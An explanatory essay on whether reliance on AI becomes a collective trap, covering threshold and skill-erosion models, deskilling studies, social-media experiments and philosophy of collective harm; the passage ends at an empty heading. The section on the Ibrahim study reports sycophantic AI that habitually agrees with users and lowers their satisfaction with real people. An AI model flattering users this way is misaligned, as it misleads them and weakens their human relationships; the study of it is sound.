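*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Granovetter (1978), built on Schelling's work on segregation. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must do something before that person does it too. Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds for rioting of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0, who will riot even if nobody else does, breaks a window. This brings in the person with a threshold of 1, then those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and soon all 100 are rioting.

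If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably blame a mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what a group does.

He also gave a rule for finding where a group will end up. Write F(r) for the share of people whose threshold is at most r. If a share r has joined so far, F(r) will have joined at the next step, so the group settles where

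F(r) = r.

The same logic can apply to friends who call one another. Suppose that for each person in a large group of friends, an evening with a chatbot is worth 5 points whatever the others do, and calling a friend is worth 10 points times the share of friends who still call one another.

| Share who still call | Value of calling | Value of the chatbot | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 5 | Everyone keeps calling |
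| 60% | 6 | 5 | People go back to calling |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | Nobody gains by switching |
| 40% | 4 | 5 | More people stop |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | Nobody starts again |

The group has two stable outcomes, one in which everyone calls and one in which nobody does, and the tipping point between them is half the group calling. Everyone gets 10 points in the first outcome and 5 in the second, so they all prefer the first. But once nobody calls, anyone who starts again alone gets 0 points instead of 5.

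A better chatbot raises the tipping point. Suppose 65 percent of the group still call, which is above the tipping point of 50 percent, so the habit can recover. Then a new version raises the value of the chatbot to 7 and the tipping point to 70 percent, and people begin to stop calling. If the company withdraws the new version when 45 percent still call, the tipping point returns to 50 percent, but the group is now below it and the habit keeps dying out.

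In a real group, some people would keep calling even if hardly anyone else did, and a gap in the thresholds can keep the habit going, just as it stopped the riot. If one of ten friends quits but the next will quit only after two others have, the other nine keep calling. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes such chains more predictable. Someone who quits on impulse can fill a gap that would otherwise have stopped the chain.

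The example also assumes that the woman calls a friend at random, without knowing who will answer. She gets 10 points only if that friend still takes calls, so the average value of calling falls as fewer friends do. If she knew which friends still pick up, she could call one of them and get the full 10 points even after most of the others had stopped. The model therefore fits activities that need a group, such as a Friday dinner or a class chat, better than it fits a friendship between two people. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists faculty seminars and casual volleyball games among Schelling's own examples of critical mass.

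### A model of fading skills

Skill erosion is the loss of an ability through lack of practice while AI does the work. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) used a mathematical model to work out when this loss would keep people from going back to doing the work themselves.

Everyone in the model does the same kind of work, with or without AI. Someone who works without AI earns s, their own skill, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (expert). Someone who works with AI earns b, the benefit of AI, which is the same for everyone. Skill grows with practice and erodes with reliance on AI:

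- without AI, ds/dt = λ(1 − s)
- with AI, ds/dt = −λs

λ is the speed at which skills change. At Lambiotte's default settings, if people reconsider how they work about once a week, skills take about five weeks to adapt. In five weeks, an expert's skill drops from 1 to 0.37 if they rely on AI, and a complete beginner's rises from 0 to 0.63 if they practice.

When people reconsider, they look at one other person chosen at random. If that person works differently, they copy the other's way of working with probability

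0.5 + 0.4 × (the other person's earnings − their own).

An expert who earns 1 and sees an AI user earning 0.5 switches to using AI with a probability of 0.3, while the AI user who sees the expert switches to the expert's way of working with a probability of 0.7. But switching doesn't give the AI user the expert's skill, so at first they earn whatever their own faded skill brings in.

Suppose everyone is an expert and one person tries AI. The experts earn 1 and the AI user earns b, so AI spreads only if b is greater than 1.

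Going back to working without AI is harder. Suppose everyone uses AI and has lost their skill, and a few people stop using it. Their skill starts near 0 and improves with practice, but every week they see AI users who earn more, and many switch back. Working without AI spreads only if these people each win over more than one AI user, on average, before switching back. Lambiotte proves that this happens only if their average skill during the time they work without AI is greater than b.

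That average is low because they soon give up. If they ignored earnings when they copied others, they would switch back about half the times they reconsidered, so they would last about two weeks and average a skill of only 0.29 over that time. At the default settings, where people do consider earnings and the least skilled give up soonest, the threshold is 0.32. A population that has lost its skill therefore returns only if b falls below about 0.32, even though b had to exceed 1 for it to adopt AI. When b is between those two values, people keep doing whatever they are already doing.

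If skills did not erode, the thresholds for adopting AI and for giving it up would both be 1. Erosion lowers only the threshold for giving it up.

### A temporary price cut

Suppose experts earn 1 and AI is worth 0.9 after the cost of a subscription. The provider cuts its price, which raises that value to 1.1, and keeps it low until everyone has switched to AI. Later it restores the old price.

| | Benefit of AI | Typical skill | How people work | Earnings |
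|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 0.9 | 1 | Without AI | 1 |
| Late in the cut | 1.1 | Near 0 | With AI | 1.1 |
| After the cut | 0.9 | Near 0 | With AI | 0.9 |

The price is back where it started, but people now earn 0.9 instead of 1. If 100 of them gave up AI, Lambiotte's formula implies they would win over only about 30 others before going back to using it. Those 30 would win over about nine, and the attempt would die out.

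Someone patient enough to give up AI could still earn more in the long run. They would lose a lot at first, but earn more than 0.9 after about 12 weeks of practice and eventually earn 1. The early losses total about five weeks of an expert's earnings, and the gain is 0.1 a week, so it takes about 50 weeks to make up the losses. People in the model never make this calculation because they compare only what they and others earn now. They are like the man who chose the chatbot each evening because he didn't count the later benefits of calling his friend. Real workers might plan ahead, or take a course that pays for the weeks of practice.

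The example also works only if people hardly ever experiment. If people choose how to work at random 2 percent of the time, there are always some AI users to copy, and some of the people working without AI have only just given it up and are still out of practice. Lambiotte finds that both outcomes are then stable only when b is between 0.48 and 0.82. At 0.9, people would have taken up AI before the price cut.

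Lambiotte's own simulations, which include this amount of experimenting, temporarily raise b from 0.6 to 1.2. If people reconsider once a week, a 15-week boost had no lasting effect in any of 20 runs. After a 16-week boost, AI use stayed high in 30 percent of runs, and after 17 weeks it stayed high in all of them. In this model, a one-month free trial would therefore do little, but four months of low prices could keep AI use high even after prices rose again.

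Doubling the speed at which people relearn a skill raises the threshold for going back from 0.32 to 0.49. The speed at which skills erode doesn't affect that threshold, because by then everyone has already lost the skill, but it does affect how long a boost has to last to lock people in. This takes about 37 weeks if skills erode at a quarter of the default speed, and about 11 weeks if they erode at four times the default speed.

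Lambiotte chose these numbers to study the mechanism and did not fit them to data, so they are not forecasts for any real occupation. But the two thresholds still differed when he tried other rules for how people imitate one another.

### Similar outputs and unchecked work

AI tends to make people's work more alike, which could hold back adoption. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which access to AI improved people's short stories but made them more similar. If readers value originality, an AI-assisted story is worth less when everyone else's is AI-assisted too.

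Frigerio and colleagues built this into a model much like Lambiotte's by subtracting from the benefit of AI an amount that grows with the share of people who use it. If that amount is 0.25 when everyone uses AI, the first person to use it loses nothing, so AI still spreads only if b is above 1. But by Lambiotte's formula, once everyone has lost their skill, people stop using AI when b falls below 0.57, instead of 0.32. If similarity reduced the benefit enough, there would be no lock-in, and the population would settle at a mixture of people who use AI and people who don't.

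More varied AI could therefore make reliance harder to reverse. In one of Frigerio and colleagues' calculations, making AI outputs more diverse lowered the benefit at which people gave up AI from 0.79 to 0.65. The benefit at which they took it up barely changed, going from 0.96 to 0.95, because early users stand out either way. As Frigerio and colleagues say, this doesn't make bland AI desirable. But it suggests that sameness does little to limit reliance where people aren't competing to be original, as in a private conversation with a chatbot, which is worth no less to someone because many others are having a similar one.

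Both models also imply that average skill is a poor guide to whether people could go back to working without AI. Lambiotte simulated several populations that started with 70 percent of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6. Everyone eventually gave up AI when the people working without it were highly skilled, but everyone ended up using it when AI users held most of the skill. This is because people imitate what they see, and they can't see the skills that AI users have stopped using, which also fade. Lambiotte estimates that a person's skill has about three times as much influence if they still work without AI.

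Frigerio and colleagues find that it also matters how often people switch between using AI and not using it. If they switch often, everyone ends up with middling skills and the population is more easily locked into relying on AI. If they stick with one way of working for months, they split into experts and people who depend on AI. The experts make it easier for others to stop relying on AI, but society becomes more unequal.

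A third model, from Hila's *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), is about whether people who use AI verify what it produces or accept it more or less as it comes. Say that two colleagues earn 3 each if both verify and 1 each if neither does. If only one verifies, the other saves time, relies on the careful colleague's work and earns 4, while the careful one falls behind and earns 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by not verifying, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both verified than if neither did. As errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them, the work gets worse for everyone.

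In the example of the friends, a group that went back to calling would keep calling, because it is worthwhile when everyone else does it. In Hila's dilemma, two colleagues who agreed to verify would each be tempted to stop the next day, and would need a lasting reason to continue, such as an employer who audits their work. Hila expects some organizations to impose such rules, and a minority elsewhere to keep verifying because they value accuracy or want to understand what they are doing. The paper classifies possible outcomes and has no data on how likely they are.

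### Doctors who had been using AI

Lambiotte and Frigerio and colleagues assume that people lose skills when they rely on AI. The best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

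Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the AI system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days when the system was off, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would reduce the number of adenomas, but more of them were men, which would increase it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal variation or an existing trend could also explain the fall. The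 review found no other study with direct evidence of doctors losing skills this way.

It is also unclear whether these doctors lost a skill or paid less attention. Three months is a short time to forget something learned over decades, and a doctor who gets used to a computer marking growths may search the screen less actively. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per patient did not change.

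A newer study found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
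| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was gone, neither group did significantly better or worse than before they had it. Six of the 13 doctors found growths less often than at the start, five more often, and two about as often, which is roughly what we would expect if AI had no lasting effect. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after AI could have been anywhere from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher than before. A loss as large as the adjusted 31 percent fall in Poland therefore looks unlikely in Norway.

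The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may go away once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian study also left out growths smaller than 5 millimeters, so it would have missed a drop in detection limited to small ones. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies.

A quick return of the skill would matter more for reversibility than the original decline, because in Lambiotte's model the speed of relearning determines whether people can go back at all. But the Polish doctors already worked without AI on some days, so their result, if AI caused it, is discouraging for anyone who hopes to preserve skills that way.

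AI may even help beginners build a lasting skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality than doctors who had trained without it, although the study had only six doctors.

### Programmers who learned with AI

People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place, as in the Turkish trial in which students practiced with GPT-4 and then did worse on an exam. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers. They had to learn Trio, an unfamiliar set of tools for the Python programming language. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Then everyone took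 a quiz without AI.

Programmers who had used AI scored 50 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for those who had not, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. This is a large difference, about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a lot of their time writing questions to the assistant. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

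How the programmers used AI seems to have mattered a great deal. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked AI about concepts scored 65 percent or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. The highest average, 86 percent, came from programmers who had AI write the code but then made sure they understood it. However, these groups were very small, and the programmers chose how to use AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn and might have done well anyway.

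Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, published the result although it reflects poorly on such tools. The trial covered about an hour of work and one quiz right afterward. It doesn't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using Trio, or whether experienced programmers forget what they already know.

Nobody has yet measured skill erosion across a whole occupation. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why that is difficult. Experiments can test what people can do without AI, but only in small groups and over short periods. AI companies have records of millions of people at work, but those records don't show what the people could do on their own. The paper doesn't present the existing evidence as proof that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

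The models' most important assumption is therefore plausible but unproven. There is fairly good evidence that people learn less when AI does their work for them. The evidence that experts lose skills they already have is much weaker, and there is almost no evidence on how long it would take them to regain those skills.

### Fewer students of computer science

A skill can also disappear from a society without anyone losing it, if older workers retire and young people don't train to replace them. The drop in US computer science enrollment in 2026 may be an early example.

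Students may be avoiding occupations they expect AI to take over, which can help make that expectation come true. Suppose employers want 100 new programmers but only 80 graduate. If employers give the remaining work to AI, the next group of prospective students sees fewer jobs, and even fewer enroll. Older programmers who might have trained new ones retire, which makes the occupation harder to rebuild.

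But employers might raise pay instead, which would draw students back. Computer science enrollment followed a similar pattern, falling for several years after the dot-com crash of the early 2000s and later growing to record levels. A student who starts in 2026 will graduate around 2030, so shortages and surpluses can last for years.

The decline may also have other causes. Computer science had grown very fast, so some of the drop may be a correction. Technology companies have been hiring fewer young people, but researchers disagree about how much of that is due to AI. Many graduate computing students in the United States come from abroad, so visa rules and competition from universities elsewhere may have contributed. Some students may have moved to related subjects, such as data science, that enrollment figures might count separately.

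Even if AI is the main cause, the students may be right to choose other subjects. If AI can write most software, society needs fewer programmers, and training as many as before would be wasteful. The decline would be a problem only if it went too far, for example by leaving too few people who can tell when AI-written code is wrong. Enrollment figures alone can't show whether it has. It would help to survey applicants about why they chose another subject, and to compare enrollment in other subjects whose graduates do work that AI can do. The figures also don't cover training for other roles, such as therapist or tutor.

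### From work to friendship

The models leave out several things that could make reliance on AI easier to avoid or reverse. One is that people can deliberately limit how they use AI. Lambiotte, who used Claude to write the code for his simulations, says he tried to use it in a way that would preserve his own skills. The people in his model can't do this, because they either work with AI and lose skill or work without it.

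This account also leaves out institutions. A hospital can test its doctors without AI, and a university can hold exams on paper. This can preserve a skill even when each person would earn more by giving it up. Institutions can also speed up the spread of AI. When an employer requires everyone to use it, adoption doesn't depend on employees copying one another.

AI can also strengthen skills, as it did in the trial at 19 universities where instructors designed the tools. Frigerio and colleagues show that lock-in disappears if people keep enough of their skill while using AI. Lambiotte gets a similar result if AI is more useful to skilled people. In one version of his model, the range of benefits over which both outcomes are stable is 0.24 wide when skill makes no difference to AI users, but only 0.05 wide when an expert gets 0.4 more out of AI than a person with no skill.

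Both models are about work and apply to friendship only by analogy. A man who has confided only in a chatbot for a year may find it awkward to call a friend, and may give up after two stilted conversations because the chatbot is easier, like the worker who tries to go back and quits before his skill returns. But no study described here has tested whether people get worse at talking to friends as they talk more to AI. Rehearsing with AI made people more likely to have a difficult conversation, which suggests the opposite.

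Restoring a friendship takes two people, while a programmer can relearn a skill alone. A friendship can be harder to restore than a skill if the friend has moved on, or much easier if a single call is enough to start again. Two friends can also agree to turn to each other again instead of to AI, without persuading anyone else.

The experiment in which people gave up AI for two weeks is mildly encouraging, since they were still less lonely than the comparison group two weeks afterward. But their friends had not taken part and presumably answered calls as usual. The experiment therefore tested whether one person can go back to calling when others have kept doing it, as in the top rows of the table about calling friends. Testing the bottom rows would require a group in which most people had already stopped calling.

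## Whether people would choose the combined result

A large change that nobody planned may still be good, like the disappearance of telephone operators. If people stop making midnight phone calls because they turn to AI instead, that alone doesn't mean anything has gone wrong.

A better test is to ask the people affected whether, knowing how things turned out, they would prefer that everyone had chosen differently. The question has to cover everyone's choices because a woman who would not give up her chatbot alone might gladly do so if her friends did too. The people affected include some who never used AI, such as a friend who no longer gets calls.

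### Three situations that look alike

Suppose each member of a group can confide either in people or in AI. The table shows, in points, how much better or worse off one member is than if everyone confided in people.

| | Only this member uses AI | Everyone uses AI | Everyone except this member uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective trap | +2 | −3 | −5 |
| Coordination problem | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| Welcome change | +2 | +4 | −1 |

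In a collective trap, each member does best by using AI whatever the others do, but they all end up 3 points worse off than if nobody had used it. The AI layoff trap has this form. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) describes another possible case. AI makes each user more productive, but it also fills the internet with AI-written text. Companies then train new models on that text, which can make the models' output less accurate and less varied for everyone.

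In a coordination problem, each person would go back to relying on people instead of AI if the others did, as in the example of friends who stop calling. If the change is welcome, nobody wants to go back.

Once everyone uses AI, these three situations look the same to an observer, because in each one anyone who stopped alone would be worse off. Researchers therefore can't distinguish them from usage figures and have to find out what people would choose if they could decide together.

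### What students would pay for everyone to quit TikTok

Alfred Kahn wanted to know what the residents of Ithaca would have pledged to keep their trains. Four economists put a similar question to college students about social media, with real money at stake. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments with more than 1,000 US students and asked users of TikTok or Instagram to put a price on three things:

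1. quitting the platform for four weeks while everyone else carried on
2. quitting for four weeks after the researchers had offered the other participants at their university money to quit too
3. having all participants at their university quit for four weeks, themselves included

For the third, students could either demand a payment or offer one.

The researchers gave students a reason to answer honestly. After a student says she needs $50 to quit, she gets a randomly chosen offer. If it is $60, she has to quit and receives $60. If it is $40, she keeps her account and receives nothing. If she exaggerates and says $80, she may miss an offer of $60 that she would have accepted. If she says $20, she may have to quit for $30, which is less than she needs.

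Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these averages for users:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To quit alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| To quit when others are asked to quit too | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| For everyone to quit | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user would want $55 to give it up, but would pay $24 to have it disappear from campus for a month. Students who did not use the platforms would pay even more, so including them raises the average payment to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram.

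These figures also show how much it costs to be left out. A student who quits TikTok alone gives up something worth $55 to her. But she was already $24 worse off than she would have been on a campus without TikTok, so quitting alone leaves her

55 + 24 = $79

worse off than if everyone had quit. For Instagram, the figure is $53. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out.

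Bursztyn and colleagues use the term "product market trap" for any case in which people use something they would prefer nobody used. Such a case could be a collective trap or a coordination problem, but the second row of the table suggests that this one is mostly a collective trap. About 70 percent of users still wanted money to quit when the researchers were asking the others to quit too, so many students would be tempted to go back if the whole campus agreed to stop. The evidence is imperfect, though, because students may have expected some of the others to turn the money down.

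Not all users felt trapped. Sixty percent of TikTok users would have paid for everyone to quit, but only 46 percent of Instagram users would have. Instagram users favored quitting on average only because those who wanted it felt more strongly than those who didn't. The students' answers also depended on the question. Only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, so some who would have paid for everyone to quit may have wanted only a month off.

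The researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps to check whether students simply dislike technology companies or dislike seeing other people on their phones. Users wanted money to give up the apps even if everyone else did too, and only 5 percent preferred a world without them.

The researchers had told students that the campus-wide break would happen only if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up. On average, participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance of this at about 45 percent. Those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more, so the average amounts may understate how much students wanted a joint break.

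Only about half of the users the researchers approached agreed to take part, and those who refused may have liked the platforms more. The study also had only 25 Instagram nonusers, according to the first version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023). Some of the researchers have since founded a company, Nomo, that helps groups take breaks from social media together, so they have a financial interest in the idea.

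### Parents who buy AI and would rather nobody had it

No study described here has put a price on everyone giving up AI. The volunteers who went without it for two weeks accepted $40 a week, but that was a price for quitting while their friends kept using it.

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, came closer to testing this in experiments with about 2,000 parents of teenagers. They asked parents how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI plan, worth $60, for their child's schoolwork if 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of other teenagers in their state used AI. Parents had a real chance of receiving the plan, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

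ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026) reports that parents were willing to pay about $11 more for AI, an increase of over 60 percent, when 80 percent of other teenagers used it than when 20 percent did. In a later experiment, parents who learned that more teenagers used AI did not rate it significantly higher, which suggests that they did not take its popularity as a sign of quality. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that parents were responding to social pressure.

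The researchers also told some parents about the Turkish experiment, in which students who had practiced with AI did worse on a later exam without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on children's skills, but they were willing to pay almost as much for it as before. But 57 percent of them said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44 percent of parents who had not been told about the experiment.

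It is unclear whether these parents face a collective trap or a coordination problem. They would pay something for the plan even if only a fifth of other teenagers used AI, which suggests a trap. But in a follow-up survey of 200 parents, most said they would not let their child use AI if the child's peers did not. If they meant it, a group of parents who got their children to stop would have little reason to let them start again.

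Parents answered yes or no to the question about a ban and gave up nothing either way, so their answers don't show how strongly they felt. Without the warning, most of them did not want a ban. They also had to compare AI with the way students learned before, which for most families did not involve a private tutor. Some parents might object to an AI that hands out answers but be happy with one that gives hints.

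### A full test for companions and tutors

A study of AI companions could recruit whole groups of friends, including members who never confide in AI. Each person would state the payment they would need to stop confiding in AI for three months, first if the others continued and then if the others had stopped. Each would also state how much they would pay for the whole group to stop, or how much they would need to be paid to accept it. The researchers would then carry out these choices in a few randomly chosen groups.

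Members of a group are in a collective trap if they would pay for everyone to stop using AI in place of people, but would each have to be paid to stop even after the others had. They have a coordination problem if each would have to be paid to stop while the others continue, but would stop without payment if the others did. If they would have to be paid even for the whole group to stop, AI is a welcome change for them.

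The break should last longer than four weeks, since friends may need time to get back into the habit of calling. Researchers could also repeat the questions at the end, when people would know better what they were choosing between. The hardest part would be checking that people had really stopped, because many confide in AI so that nobody finds out.

A test for AI tutoring would have to include everyone the students compete with. Suppose researchers ask the families at one school whether they would all give up AI tutoring, but their children sit the same university entrance exam as children from other schools. The parents may refuse because their children would fall behind those at other schools. Researchers might then wrongly conclude that the parents welcome AI tutoring, when they use it only to keep up. Researchers should also specify whether families would get human tutoring instead or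 none at all, and they should ask tutors as well as parents.

### When using AI changes what people want

People may also answer differently before and after they get used to AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophantic AI, which habitually agrees with its users, with a neutral version of the same model that offered several points of view without taking sides.

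In one experiment, 592 people described a personal problem and named someone they would normally discuss it with. They then discussed the problem with one of the two AIs and said how they expected a conversation with that person to go. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to be understood (by 0.18 standard deviations) and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26).

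A longer experiment followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Those assigned to an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. At the end, users of the neutral AI felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale. Among users of the sycophantic AI, that gap was only 0.13 points. They spent just as much time with other people, but rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral AI.

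Ibrahim and colleagues ran a separate experiment to check whether the sycophantic AI had turned users against the people they were complaining about. A single conversation with it did not make users blame the other person more. The researchers think users instead came to expect the same easy understanding from people that they got from AI.

When 500 people tried three unlabeled styles of AI, 54.6 percent preferred to continue with the sycophantic one over the neutral one or the one that challenged them. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

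These effects are small, and nobody knows whether they would grow or fade over a year. The researchers chose topics where agreement might do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. The main comparisons were with a neutral AI, so they show the effect of flattery rather than of AI in general. The sycophantic AI had no detectable effect on how well users felt other people understood them.

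Still, if AI can change how people judge their friends, their later approval of AI is weak evidence that the change was good. Suppose that in January a woman rates an evening with her friend at 8 and an evening with a chatbot at 6. By December, after months of the chatbot's flattery, she rates the friend at 5 and the chatbot at 7, although the friend is as kind and funny as ever. In January she would have voted against a world where everyone confides in AI, and in December she would vote for it, perhaps only because she has become used to being flattered.

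Her first vote isn't ideal evidence either, since she had never lived that way. Complaints from people who already use a product, like the students who would pay to get rid of TikTok, are more convincing because getting used to a product would normally make them like it more.

One reply is that all tastes come from experience. The woman enjoyed her friend's company in January partly because she had grown up among people who listened to one another. That taste is no more natural than her taste in December, and nobody has the right to decide that her earlier self was the real one. Overriding what she wants now for her own good would be paternalism.

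This is a good reason not to take away her chatbot, but it doesn't make her approval better evidence, and it still matters why her tastes changed. She may have discovered that her friend interrupts her and gives bad advice, in which case she knows more than she did in January. Or she may have lost patience with anyone who doesn't agree with her at once. She could try to find out by going without the chatbot for a month and then rating both again. If she rates the friend 8 again, the December ratings probably reflected habit.

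It also isn't paternalistic for a group to decide together to stop using AI in place of people. Nor is it paternalistic to worry about the friend, who never chose the change.

### People who would vote to keep AI

People with little access to human help may prefer the new situation even if most others do not. Many of the surveyed AI users with serious mental health problems had no one they trusted to talk to. If everyone gave up AI, these people would lose the only thing they could talk to and might get nothing in return.

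Bursztyn and colleagues' theory of social media also predicts that users will disagree about whether they are better off with a platform. The first people to join usually benefit, since so few others are on it that they would miss little by staying off. Those who join later are more likely to do so because everyone else has. The same may be true of AI companions if the first people to confide in them have no one to call late at night, and others follow once their friends stop answering their calls.

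Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects of flattering AI were concentrated among people with weaker social ties, who might be expected to suffer more because they have fewer friends to contradict it.

When people disagree, the result of the test can depend on whether one counts votes or dollars. Suppose 24 of the 30 families in a class would each pay $10 a month for a class without AI tutors, while the other six, who can't afford any other help, would each have to be paid $50 a month to accept one. The families would vote 24 to 6 against AI tutors, but the dollar totals favor keeping them, because without them the six families would lose $300 a month and the others would gain only $240.

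But if researchers asked the six families what they would pay to keep AI tutors, rather than how much they would need to be paid to give them up, each might say only $20, because that is all they can spare. Their total would be $120, and the result would again go against AI tutors. Tests that use money give less weight to poor families, who in this case have the most to lose. A fair report would therefore give the results separately for people with and without other sources of help.

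### Harmless torturers

Even if people would reject the combined result, each of them may reasonably think that their own choice makes no difference. The philosopher Derek Parfit invented a well-known case about this in 1984, which McMahan (2021) retells. Each of a thousand torturers gives his own victim a thousand electric shocks, which are too weak to feel individually but agonizing in total. Each torturer plainly acts wrongly. Suppose instead that each torturer presses a button that gives one imperceptible shock to each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer just as much, but every torturer can say that nobody would have felt any difference if he had stayed at home.

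The case resembles Quinn's self-torturer, except that different people take the small steps. Parfit also described a version in which the small acts help people, and Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* uses both cases. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water that they can pour into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. Each pint gives each man about one more drop, which he won't notice, but together the pints relieve the men's thirst.

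Parfit suggested that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act harms nobody by itself. On this view, someone who stops calling friends could be doing wrong if many people stop and everyone ends up lonelier.

### A tutor who quits when she loses her tenth pupil

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, thinks the ordinary rule of judging acts by their expected results is enough. His main example is a shopper who wonders whether buying a chicken causes any more chickens to suffer. If the butcher orders 25 more each time he sells 25, most purchases change nothing. But each has a 1 in 25 chance of leading to an order for 25 chickens, so on average buying one chicken causes one more to suffer.

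The same reasoning applies to a tutor who has 30 pupils and will quit if she loses ten. A family that leaves makes a difference only if exactly nine others leave too. Suppose the chance of that is 1 in 10, and that each of the 20 remaining families would lose $150 if she quit. The expected harm to them is

0.1 × 20 × $150 = $300.

The family may switch to an AI tutor if it would gain $400, but it should stay if it would gain $200, even though there is a nine in ten chance that its leaving would not hurt the other families.

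If exactly ten families leave, each of them could have kept the tutor in her job by staying, whether it was the first to leave or the tenth. If 12 leave, no family could have done so alone.

The calculation depends heavily on that 1 in 10 chance. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against relying on expected results in this way. One difficulty is that many systems have slack. A tutor with a waiting list can replace ten pupils within a week, and one with savings may keep teaching without them. If the chance that the family's choice matters is 1 in 100, the expected harm is only $30, and the family may leave with a clear conscience.

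Kagan accepts that people have no reason of this kind to hold back if they know their act will change nothing. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, makes the same point about someone surrounded by people who are determined to do harm whatever he does. Cooperating alone would be pointless, and the others are at fault.

Kagan's argument seems not to apply to the torturers, because no single shock appears to have even a small chance of making a difference that anyone can feel. Kagan replies that such a case is impossible. Suppose someone asks the victim after each shock whether he is in pain. At the start he says no, and after a thousand shocks he says yes, so at some point his answer must change. At least one shock therefore makes a difference he can feel, and any torturer might be the one who gives it.

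This is less conclusive than it looks, because the victim might feel nothing new at the moment his answer changes. His answer might change only because "pain" has no sharp boundary, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap of sand.

### Nefsky's objection

Nefsky, who replied to Kagan in 2011, also objects to Parfit's appeal to what people do together. A torturer can ask why his act belongs to the harmful set if the victims would have suffered just as much without it, and calling him a member of the group doesn't answer the question.

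She considers a more developed version by the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who holds that people share responsibility for what they intentionally do together. If two friends have a picnic and one of them spreads the blanket over a flower bed, the other owes the gardener an apology too. But the other friend did nothing wrong, so people can share responsibility for a harm without having acted wrongly. Kutz's account also doesn't directly cover people who contribute to a harm without any common purpose, as drivers do when they pollute the air. People who confide in chatbots are like the drivers, since none of them is trying to help make society lonelier.

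An appeal to fairness has the same problem. If an extra person's effort could not help keep a community going, it is hard to see why fairness would demand it, even though leaving the work to others may seem unfair. Nefsky concludes that none of these approaches works unless a person's act could play a significant part in causing the outcome. She thinks philosophers still need to explain how an act can help or harm when it seems to make no difference, and she does not conclude that the torturers did nothing wrong.

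### What this means for someone deciding tonight

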